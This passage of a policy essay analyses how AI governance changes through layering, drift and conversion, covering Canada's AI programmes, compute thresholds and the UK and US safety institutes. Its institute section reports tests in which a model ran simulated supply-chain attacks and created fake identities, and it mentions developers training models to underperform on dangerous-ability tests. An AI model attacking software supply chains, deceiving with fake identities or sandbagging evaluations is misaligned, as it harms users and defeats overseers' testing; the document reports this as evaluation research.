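| AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | C$50 million | Industry department, CIFAR, National Research Council | Understanding and reducing risks of advanced AI | Nothing |
| Compute strategy, December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion | Industry department | Computing power under Canadian control | Nothing |
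| "AI for All", June 2026 | About C$2.3 billion | AI minister, with the industry and jobs ministers and many agencies | Wide adoption, public literacy, national champions | No programme closed; a privacy law to be replaced if Parliament agrees |

The spending programmes count as layering under the procedure for classifying events. AIDA was an attempted layer that never became part of the policy mix. The planned privacy law would be the only real displacement in the sequence.

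### What party politics can and cannot explain

The Liberal Party governed Canada throughout this period, so the pattern can't have come from a new party wanting to drop or relabel its predecessor's work. The change of prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Carney in March 2025 may explain the move away from a single AI law, but most of the layers date from before Carney took office.

Veto points don't explain much either, although the theory of gradual change links layering to strong ones. The Liberals had no majority in the House of Commons while AIDA was before it, which may have slowed the bill. But most of the spending programmes could have ended without a vote. A cabinet could have let them lapse when their money ran out, but extended them instead. The more likely reasons are the influence of the constituencies and ministers' belief that the research programmes had succeeded. Canada's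 record doesn't show how much each contributed, because no minister is known to have tried and failed to close one of these programmes.

### The institute and binding rules since June 2026

The safety institute has gained money and partners but no new powers. It has been promised C$50 million and has a renewed agreement with its British counterpart. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) dates the renewal to 13 October and lists regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of the most advanced models, joint work on standards, and plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The agreement does not require developers to hand over models for testing.

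The government has also put safety money elsewhere. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reports that in September AI minister Evan Solomon pointed to C$150 million for work on safer AI by Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist. That is three times the sum for the institute's expansion. Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models the same month. By December, he and Solomon were both promoting a "global technology stability board", according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. Each of these may do good, but they also follow the familiar pattern in which a new concern leads to a new body or agreement before anyone has widened the existing body's mandate.

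Binding rules have moved more slowly. The government introduced the strategy, an online safety bill and a privacy bill within about two weeks in June (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Neither bill is a general AI law, and neither had become law by 5 December.

The online safety bill, C-34, called the Safe Social Media Act, would ban accounts for children under 16 on large social media platforms unless the platform earns an exemption. It also covers major AI chatbots. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), chatbot companies would have to act "responsibly", lower the risk that their products pass on harmful content, and have a protocol for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These duties concern what a chatbot tells its users, which is separate from work such as testing a model before release for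 its ability to break into computer networks.

The bill is in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expects the committee to take up amendments in the new year, and since the Liberals now have a majority, the minister in charge will decide which succeed. The duties depend on a Digital Safety Commission that doesn't exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP citing the government's estimate that it will take 12 to 18 months or more before the commission has members and can issue rules and guidance. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, full supervision of chatbots is therefore unlikely before 2028. The courts could delay it further. MediaPolicy.ca considers the age ban open to challenge on free-expression grounds, as happened in France.

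The privacy bill, C-36, would replace the existing federal privacy rules for business with a new act (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). It is the Liberals' third attempt, after two earlier bills failed (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*). The act would allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue and create new rights concerning automated decisions, but would probably not take effect until around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). A new regulator, rather than the existing privacy commissioner, would enforce it. That regulator would cover both privacy and online safety, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*. It could settle some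 conflicts between the two internally, but it would also start with two large mandates.

### Does the Canadian mix hold together?

The goals are coherent, but only narrowly. The strategy's central argument is that people adopt AI when they trust it, so safety supports growth. That is plausible, and it makes most of the goals compatible. Sovereignty is harder to reconcile with the rest, because Canada wants most businesses to use AI by 2034 but also wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, who now own most of the data centres and cloud services. Firms in a hurry will often buy the foreign product. The government's approach is to build at home where possible and otherwise to work with allies or buy on the market, which keeps the two goals compatible by leaving open how much of each it wants.

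Consistency is weaker, and the two bills are the best example. One aims to give people more control over their personal data, while the other would make platforms establish users' ages. MediaPolicy.ca expects most adults to pass based on their past activity, but anyone who might be close to 16 would need to show photo identification or have their face scanned. The conflict is worse because, as Geist complains, platforms would have to check ages before they could seek an exemption, so some people would hand over sensitive data to services that later turn out not to need it. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told the committee that the ban should wait until the commission can assess exemptions. Her amendment would remove much of the conflict while keeping both bills.

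In National Magazine's *Canada's AI strategy*, Brent Arnold, a lawyer and chair of the Canadian Internet Society, warns of other clashes, with companies having to deal with conflicting laws and separate safety assessments for different platforms. He is predicting the effects of laws that nobody has yet applied. Some overlaps may be harmless. Researchers can already get computing time through one public body and will later get it from the new supercomputer too, which is useful if the first source is full.

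The mix does worst on congruence. The oldest layer serves its own goal well, since Canada still has leading scientists, but it does much less for the newer goal of adoption. By the strategy's own figures, 78 percent of firms that don't use AI see no benefit in it for what they sell, and funding more professors will not change their minds. The regional programmes and the health project suit adoption better, but they are new. The government also wants Canadians to know which AI systems are safe, but it relies on an institute that can't demand access to models and on a voluntary certificate. Companies with problems to hide have the least reason to take part. Layering has left Canada with several safety instruments, none of which requires companies to have their systems tested.

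### The case for coordinating the rules Canada already has

Some people would call this a sensible division of labour rather than a patchwork. AI causes harm in particular settings, and most of them already have rules. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans has a banking supervisor, and an employer who uses it to screen applicants must obey human rights law. Regulators who know the field can judge such uses better than a new AI office could, and Parliament can amend one existing law faster than it can write a general one. Under the constitution, the provinces run schools and hospitals, so a federal statute would reach only part of what happens there. Solomon has summed up his aim as regulation that is "light, tight and right".

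AIDA's history partly supports this view. Arnold, who does want AI regulated directly, recalls that the main complaint about the bill was that it left almost everything to later regulations, so companies couldn't know whether they would comply. A broad statute about a fast-moving technology will often have that fault. But Geist makes the same complaint about C-34, which leaves dozens of key questions to regulations. Updating rules one field at a time doesn't avoid the problem, and it can raise the same unanswered questions in several laws.

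The argument is strongest for harms that an existing regulator already looks for and weakest for dangers that span many fields, such as a general model that can help with cyberattacks in any of them. No banking supervisor or privacy office is responsible for testing such a model before its release, and better coordination among them would not change that. Teresa Scassa, a law professor in Ottawa, concludes that the government does not intend to pass a broad law on AI risk. A broad law may not be necessary, because a short act giving the existing safety institute the right to test the most capable models would close the gap, though it would also add another instrument to a mix that already has too many.

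## Drift, or rules that stay the same while the technology changes

A policy can also change without anyone adding to it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) looked at American social programmes that had mostly survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s. Their rules were still much the same, but incomes had become less stable, more parents were raising children alone, and fewer low-paid workers got health insurance through their jobs. The programmes therefore covered a smaller share of the risks families faced, a change Hacker called drift.

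Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) later added intent to the definition. In *Drift and conversion*, they say that drift occurs when people "deliberately" hold a rule in place while its context changes and alters its effects. They expect drift where a rule's effects are sensitive to its context, where the rule has no built-in way to update, and where opponents can easily block an update.

### The American minimum wage

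The US federal minimum wage is an example of drift. Congress last raised it on 24 July 2009, from $6.55 to $7.25 an hour, according to Michigan Public's *It has now been 15 years since the federal minimum wage rose* (2024). It is still $7.25 because the law does not link the rate to prices, and each increase takes a new act of Congress.

The federal minimum wage has lost 34 percent of its real value since 2009 according to Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Minimum Wage*, and 30 percent according to Economic Policy Institute's *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*. The estimates probably differ because they use different price indexes. The Economic Policy Institute has used one that accounts for shoppers switching to cheaper goods, which usually shows lower inflation. On these estimates, $7.25 now buys what $4.79 or $5.08 bought in 2009, and Congress would have to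 raise the rate to $10.98 or $10.36 to restore its 2009 value. A full-time worker on the federal minimum earns $15,080 a year. In 2025 that was below the official poverty threshold of $15,650, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *The minimum wage is now the lowest it’s been in 70 years*.

The law now also affects fewer people. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that about 1 percent of hourly workers earned the federal minimum or less in 2024, compared with 13 percent in 1979, partly because 30 states have set higher rates. Opponents of an increase therefore argue that $7.25 is no longer the real wage floor. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the national average minimum wage was $12.13 in January 2026. But CEPR's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low* points out that 20 states still have an effective minimum of $7.25.

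People can agree that this is drift and still disagree about whether it is bad. Someone who believes that minimum wages destroy jobs can accept every figure above and be glad that Congress did nothing.

### Drift, neglect, weak enforcement and conversion

The table uses invented variations on the minimum wage to separate drift from three things that resemble it.

| What happens | What has changed | Name |
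|---|---|---|
| Prices rise by half while the rate stays at $7.25 | The circumstances | Drift |
| Nobody looks at the law for ten years, but prices stay flat | Nothing | Neglect without drift |
| The labour department tells inspectors to ignore small underpayments | How strictly officials apply the rule | Weak enforcement |
| Officials start using wage inspections mainly to find workers without visas | The purpose | Conversion |

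Neglect often leads to drift, but a rule that gets plenty of attention can drift too. The minimum wage, for example, still gets attention from both parties. The Cato Institute quotes Democratic and Republican members of Congress complaining about stagnant pay.

Weak enforcement is harder to separate from drift. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, count it as drift when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with the number of people or firms they have to inspect. Suppose inspectors visit a tenth of all firms each year. If the number of firms doubles, the same inspectors can visit only a twentieth, and the policy has drifted. If the minister instead dismisses half the inspectors, the inspection rate falls by the same amount, but because of a decision rather than drift. A researcher can't tell the two apart from the inspection rate alone and has to find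 out whether the number of firms or the number of inspectors changed.

Hacker and colleagues' example of conversion is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which Congress passed to break up business trusts. Companies persuaded federal courts that union organising was also "in restraint of trade" and used the act against workers.

### Whether drift has to be deliberate

Hacker's 2004 article accepts that drift can be wholly inadvertent, though he thinks much of it is not. Howlett and Rayner are stricter and describe the changed effect as what the policy's designer wants. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* argues instead that drift itself is unintended, and that researchers should ask separately whether anyone noticed it, whether policymakers tried to correct it, and, if they did not, how people adjusted. Galvin and Hacker take a middle position. They think opponents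 often block updates on purpose, but that drift can also happen because reformers lack the votes or lawmakers have other priorities.

A definition of drift that requires intent would leave out the early part of one of Hacker's own examples. In 1974 Congress passed a law on workplace benefits, mainly pensions, with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. The clause mattered little at first because most employers bought cover from insurers. As states tried to extend health coverage, companies rushed to set up exempt plans. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily. But its effect was already changing before anyone had a reason to defend it.

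Intent is also hard to observe, because a legislator who quietly opposes an update and one who is busy with other bills may behave the same way. It is easier to test whether somebody had the power to update the rule and did not. Motives still matter when choosing a remedy. If people have forgotten a rule, a reminder may be enough, but if opponents are blocking an update, supporters need more votes or a mechanism that works without a vote.

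### The politics that drift produces

Galvin and Hacker followed four American policies from the middle of the twentieth century to see how drift affects later politics. Drift had reduced people's protection in labour law and health care, but had expanded the programmes in welfare and disability insurance. Congress eventually passed major reforms of health care and welfare, but not of labour law or disability insurance.

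The main US law on unions in private companies dates from 1935, and Congress last revised it in 1959. In 1992 and 1994, reform bills had majorities in both chambers but failed in the Senate, where a minority can block a vote. By 2018, 6.4 percent of private-sector workers belonged to a union, down from about a third in the 1940s. The Supreme Court had ruled that the federal law left states little room to write better union laws of their own.

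Workers' advocates therefore worked around the old law. They persuaded states to pass employment laws, which give rights to individual workers instead of strengthening unions. New organisations formed to help people the old law served badly, such as domestic workers and day labourers. But many union contracts send complaints to private arbitration, which can leave workers without the protection of the new state laws, and the new organisations compete with unions for scarce money.

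The other cases followed a similar course. Old supporters of a policy adapted or lost influence, new groups formed, and both looked for solutions that left the drifting rule in place. For instance, Congress kept the basic structure of disability insurance, which pays people who cannot work, and in 1990 passed a separate law against discrimination that defines disability more broadly. Lawyers for employers have since argued that a former employee who receives the insurance must be unable to work, so the employer does not have to accommodate them.

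Drift is therefore one cause of layering. People who cannot change an outdated rule add something beside it, which then has to work with the old rule. The higher state minimum wages are a simple example. Those who gain from drift may also come to accept a reform they used to block, because drift can become inconvenient for them, for example when they face conflicting rules in different states.

Galvin and Hacker chose cases of long and serious drift, all from the United States, where blocking legislation is unusually easy. They did not compare these cases with policies that lawmakers had kept up to date. They added a milder case, mortgage rules that disadvantaged women until Congress acted in 1974, and found similar but weaker responses. The study is good evidence of how people respond to drift, but it cannot show how often drift produces a patchwork.

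### A precedent from biotechnology

In 1986 the US government decided to regulate genetically engineered organisms under existing laws. The Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided the work among three agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would deal with risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency with pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration with the safety of food and animal feed.

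USDA's powers came from laws against plant pests, organisms that injure or sicken plants. Its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) therefore regulated an engineered organism if it contained genetic material from a plant pest, or if APHIS found that it was likely to be a plant pest. Developers of a regulated plant had to get a permit or notify APHIS before growing it outdoors. To sell it freely, they had to petition APHIS and show that it posed no greater pest risk than an ordinary plant.

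This was an odd way to find genetically engineered crops, but it worked because of how scientists made them. In the 1980s and 1990s, modifying a plant required viruses or bacteria that count as plant pests, according to Scientific American's *Gene-Edited CRISPR Mushroom Escapes U.S. Regulation*. The pest material was a by-product of the method and had little to do with whether the finished crop was dangerous.

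Then the method changed. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Penn State University, used the gene-editing technique CRISPR to make a white mushroom that browns more slowly and contains no DNA from a plant pest. In October 2015 Yang asked APHIS whether the rules applied, and on 13 April 2016 the agency said they did not. Penn State calls the mushroom the first CRISPR-edited crop that needed no USDA review. By then, about 30 other gene-edited organisms had avoided review, according to Agri-Pulse (2016).

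APHIS had applied the rule as written, so this was drift, not conversion. The result also fit poorly with the framework's principle that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics rather than by how it was made. Two mushrooms with the same shelf life could receive different treatment if one contained a small piece of bacterial DNA.

In May 2020, after about 15 years of proposals, the agency updated its rules with what is known as the SECURE rule. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and set up a quicker review for the rest. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*. Critics thought the rule was too lax. The Congressional Research Service quotes a consumer group's warning that most engineered and edited plants would now "escape any oversight".

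On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the new rule. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the court found the agency's reasoning inadequate on two points. APHIS had dismissed the concern that engineered plants could become weeds, although it had raised that concern itself in earlier attempts to update the rules. It had also failed to analyse conflicting evidence about the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce. Decisions that APHIS had already made remained valid (APHIS, 2024), but the old rules came back for new products.

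They were still in use at the end of 2026. APHIS had planned an interim rule for that year but had not issued it by March. In May USDA (2026) asked the public what should replace the current system. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, USDA concedes in the request that the regulations do not clearly account for major advances "since the late 1980s" and says that engineered plants have not turned out to pose a distinct set of risks. One option is to stop treating engineered organisms as a separate category, according to MoFo's *USDA Seeks Comments on a Future Regulatory Framework for Modified Organisms* (2026). On 9 November APHIS announced another petition under the old procedure, for an engineered corn (Bergeson, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, 2026).

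If USDA is right about the risks, the drift did little harm by letting edited plants through, and did more by keeping older types under review when they didn't need it. The rule was still flawed, because it would have let a dangerous edited plant through just as easily. Such rules can be updated. In June 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation with simpler approvals for gene-edited plants, according to *EU passes gene editing regulation* (Davies, 2026).

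### Computing thresholds

Like the plant-pest trigger, a threshold in the EU AI Act relies on an indirect sign of what the regulator wants to know. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks it poses to society at large, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Lawmakers chose computing power because developers can estimate it before training ends and more of it has generally produced more capable models.

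A common approximation shows how the sign can fail. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Take two invented models:

- The older one has 400 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the presumption applies.
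- The newer one is just as capable, thanks to better data and a better design, but has only 150 billion parameters. With the same number of tokens it takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption does not apply.

If the older model could help with cyberattacks, so could the newer one. If we also assume that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a model as capable as the older one would fall below the threshold after about 15 months. The threshold also counts only the computing used in training, although developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it.

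A fixed threshold can also drift in the other direction. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10²⁵ operations, and the law starts to cover models that are nowhere near the most advanced. A government therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before it can tell whether to raise or lower it. Regulators would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but raise it as computing becomes cheaper if they want to catch only the few most advanced models.

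The AI Act provides for much of this. The European Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. (The EU has since amended the Act and delayed parts of it.) Drift therefore only begins when an efficient model falls below the threshold. The law loses its effect if the Commission then neither designates the model nor changes the threshold.

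### Britain's existing regulators

Britain's approach was closer to the American one of 1986. In March 2023 the government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* proposed that existing regulators use their current powers to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. It proposed no new regulator and no general AI law. The principles had no legal force at first, though the government expected to later require regulators to take account of them.

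This works best for a product that clearly belongs to one field. British rules on medical devices, for instance, apply to software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so they can cover an app sold for diagnosing skin cancer. They usually don't cover a general chatbot if its developer makes no medical claims, even if many people show it pictures of their moles. When medical software mostly came from companies that sold it as such, the maker's intention was a good guide to how people would use it. It becomes a poorer guide as people turn to general models, although the wording of the rule stays the same.

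Other risks had no regulator from the start. The financial regulator can look at how a bank uses AI, and the data protection regulator at what a developer does with personal data, but in 2023 neither had the job of testing whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. This is better described as a gap than as drift, because general-purpose models were already on the market when the white paper appeared. Drift has probably widened the gap as those models became more capable, but measuring by how much would require knowing what share of AI's risks the regulators covered in 2023 and what share they cover now.

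Later that year the government set up an institute, since renamed, to test advanced models. The institute could examine models that companies agreed to share but had no legal power to demand them. This matches the pattern Galvin and Hacker describe, in which a new body works around old mandates and leaves them unchanged.

### Three ways of keeping a rule up to date

Indexing links a number in a rule to a published measure, so the number changes without a new decision. Some American states index their minimum wages to inflation. Others have scheduled a series of increases, after which the legislature must act again. Indexing is attractive where opponents are strong, because they have to win a vote to stop the updates rather than just block a vote on each one.

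Indexing a threshold depends on a measure that people trust. Even with prices, the choice of index changes what an indexed federal minimum wage would be today by about 60 cents. AI has no equivalent of a consumer price index. A legislator could link a threshold to scores on a standard test of dangerous abilities, but developers might train their models to do badly on it, and the test would lose its value once every new model passed. Linking the threshold to the largest training run of the year would be easier and would keep the law focused on the leading companies, but the law would stop covering last year's models even though they were no safer than before.

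Review dates make somebody look at a rule again. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires a state department to advise every year, from 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions. This helps keep the rule from being forgotten, but the legislature can ignore the advice. A stronger version lets the rule expire unless lawmakers renew it. That forces a decision, but it favors those who want no rule at all, because they can abolish it by blocking the renewal. An expiry date may therefore be worse than drift for a safety rule with powerful opponents.

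Delegation gives an agency or minister the power to update the details. This is usually quicker than passing a law, and experts can respond to developments that a formula doesn't cover. But updates can still be slow and short-lived, as the American biotechnology case shows. APHIS had the power to rewrite its rules and presidents of both parties wanted them modernised, but the update took about 15 years and lasted four. The court objected to the agency's reasoning without denying its power to update the rules. An agency that expects a lawsuit should therefore keep a record of the evidence against its proposal and answer its own earlier doubts.

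Delegated power can also go unused, or a new government can use it to weaken the rule. The AI Act guards against misuse by allowing the European Parliament or the member states' governments, acting through the Council, to veto a change to the threshold. They could also veto a change that is needed. If the Commission proposes no change, the threshold stays at 10²⁵.

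## Conversion and displacement, or new purposes and replaced policies

Displacement replaces a rule or body, while conversion keeps it and changes its purpose. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the main US executive order on AI safety. The government testing institute that had developed alongside the order stayed open, and in June it got a new name and new tasks. People disagree about what became of the safety work, partly because some treat the new name as proof that the institute's purpose changed, while others think the old purpose must have survived because the institute stayed open.

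### A test for conversion

A researcher can compare a public body's mandate (its official purpose), staff, budget, legal powers and output at two dates. The table shows the patterns to look for.

| Change | Mandate | Staff and budget | Powers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name only | New wording | Same | Same | Same |
| Conversion | New purpose, written or unwritten | Mostly carried over | Mostly carried over | Serves the new purpose |
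| Displacement | Ends with the old body | The successor has its own | The successor has its own | Comes from the successor |
| Exhaustion | Same | Too small for the work | Same | Shrinks |

Of the five points, output should count for more than the mandate, because a minister can rewrite a mandate in an afternoon, while output takes months of skilled work. Suppose an institute publishes ten studies a year, four on weapons, three on cyberattacks and three on biased decisions, and the government then renames it. If the next ten studies divide in the same way, only the name has changed. If the same staff publish four on weapons, six on cyberattacks and none on bias, the government has converted part of the institute. If the government instead closes the institute and a new agency publishes the original mix of studies, that is displacement, even though the output hasn't changed.

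An institute's output can also shift because the world has changed. If AI models become much better at breaking into computers, a testing institute will probably study hacking more, whatever its mandate, so a researcher has to ask what the staff would have done under the old mandate. That question is easier to answer when an institute drops a topic. AI systems did not stop making biased decisions in 2025, so if an institute stopped studying bias that year, it did so by choice.

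Staff and budget are the hardest points to check for the British and American institutes, because both institutes sit inside larger departments whose accounts do not always list them separately.

### Britain's institute

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a broad remit, from bias and misinformation to the risk of people losing control of AI. Labour won the July 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

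The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle also promises that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing little on bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, suggested this when he said the institute had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate, which fairly describes the wording.

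Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department would deal with bias, one of the dropped topics, through other schemes. One is the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public can download them. The letter still accepts that risks may come from people who misuse models and "from the models themselves", though the word "security" might seem to exclude the second kind.

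The institute's later work supports this. In September 2026 it published tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other programs depend on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model did so in 29.2 percent of the simulations and created fake identities along the way. The tests involved no real systems. They examined the model's own conduct, which was also part of the 2023 mandate.

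The AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network that the institute built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. It has stronger defences than the institute's earlier network, and its designers left no deliberate way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

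The institute was founded to run this kind of test, and its tests are now harder than they were in 2023. Many of the people are also the same. Hogarth stayed on as chair through the renaming, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) lists among its contributors Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Christopher Summerfield, who were already leading research there in 2024. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the interior ministry, but it did not gain the legal power to demand models from developers.

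The British case is a partial conversion because the government cut social topics from the institute's mandate and added crime, but kept the testing of dangerous abilities. Models' growing hacking skills may explain part of the attention to cyberattacks, and the institute would probably have built something like Zero Energy even under its old name.

### The American institute

The US Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Its early tasks included developing standards for testing models and ways to mark AI-generated content, and providing places for researchers to study risks. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

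The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mandate. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The statement does not mention marking AI-generated content, and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. But Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) says CAISI still evaluates the safety of systems, with more attention to their commercial potential.

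Defending companies against foreign rules is a new purpose for CAISI, and it fits badly with testing those companies' products. If CAISI finds that an American model is dangerous, the finding gives foreign governments a reason to regulate that model. The two tasks can coexist as long as the findings stay confidential or concern foreign models, which gives CAISI a bad incentive to avoid publishing findings about American ones.

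In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After the renaming it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, in line with its new interest in competitors. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the institute "tiny" and reports that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The first director had left in February 2025, and a later one, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The institute also had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

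| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Dropped bias and free speech; added crime | Dropped the wider safety aims; added competition and resistance to foreign rules |
| Staff and budget | Same chair and several of the same lead researchers; one new team | Changes of director, then no permanent one |
| Powers | None to demand models, before or after | Voluntary agreements, before and after |
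| Output | Harder tests, still published | Published tests, then none |
| Result | Partial conversion | Fuller conversion, with signs of decline |

Signs of decline are ambiguous, because a body that stops publishing may have stopped testing or may be testing in secret for the White House and the security agencies. Outsiders can't tell which, and anyone who relied on the published results loses them either way.

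Both cases fit the theory of gradual change, which predicts conversion where defenders have few vetoes and the rules leave much room for interpretation. Ministers had created both institutes without a statute, so ministers could redirect them with a speech or a press release, and could have closed them almost as easily. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie attributes the American institute's survival to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Developers have a reason to want such a body because it gives them a single point of contact in government, but no record shows that their support was decisive.

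### What became of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest safety duty required companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and their safety test results. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts these two reporting requirements as the order's only main categories of regulation on companies. Most of the other provisions were instructions to federal agencies.

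The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to let presidents direct industry for national defence. Republican critics objected that the act was never meant for supervising software developers. They were describing conversion, the use of an existing policy for a new purpose. A Republican administration later did something similar with another old law.

By January 2025 some of the order's tasks were finished and others had barely started.

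| Duty | Carried out by January 2025 | Afterwards | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report on the most powerful models | Commerce had begun asking for reports; a rule for regular ones was only a proposal | Lapsed; voluntary access to models from June 2026 | Abolition, then a voluntary substitute |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | Proposed rule | Lapsed | Abolition |
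| Agencies check AI that affects people's safety or rights | Binding guidance, March 2024 | New guidance, April 2025, with checks on "high-impact" AI | Displacement |
| Officials set conditions for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Framework, April 2024 | An order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it | Displacement ordered |
| NIST writes guidance on the risks of generative AI | Published July 2024 | Remained available; NIST was told in July 2025 to remove some social topics from its main risk framework | Survival, with revision of related guidance |

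Three days after revoking the order, Trump signed another that told officials to review everything done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Finished guidance could survive that review because people could still read it without the order, whereas the reporting duty depended on the government continuing to require reports. Few if any released models had crossed the 10²⁶ threshold by then, so the revocation mainly deprived officials of information about later, more capable models.

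Whether the reporting duty counts as abolished or displaced depends on the dates compared. Nothing replaced it for more than 16 months, which makes this a plain abolition. Someone comparing 2024 with late 2026 would find a new arrangement for early information on powerful models and might call the change displacement, but that would leave out the gap, during which the technology advanced a great deal.

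### The voluntary order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, this led to an executive order on 2 June. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* groups the order's instructions into four areas, one of which covers a secret method for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers.

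Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that this does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

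Biden's order required companies to hand over information, while the new one asks them to share the model itself voluntarily. Officials can learn far more from a model than from a report, but only if the company agrees to share it. The new order is also narrower in subject, because its threshold covers only cyber abilities. That threshold is based on tested ability rather than computing power, so it should drift less as training becomes more efficient. But because the tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether officials apply them evenly.

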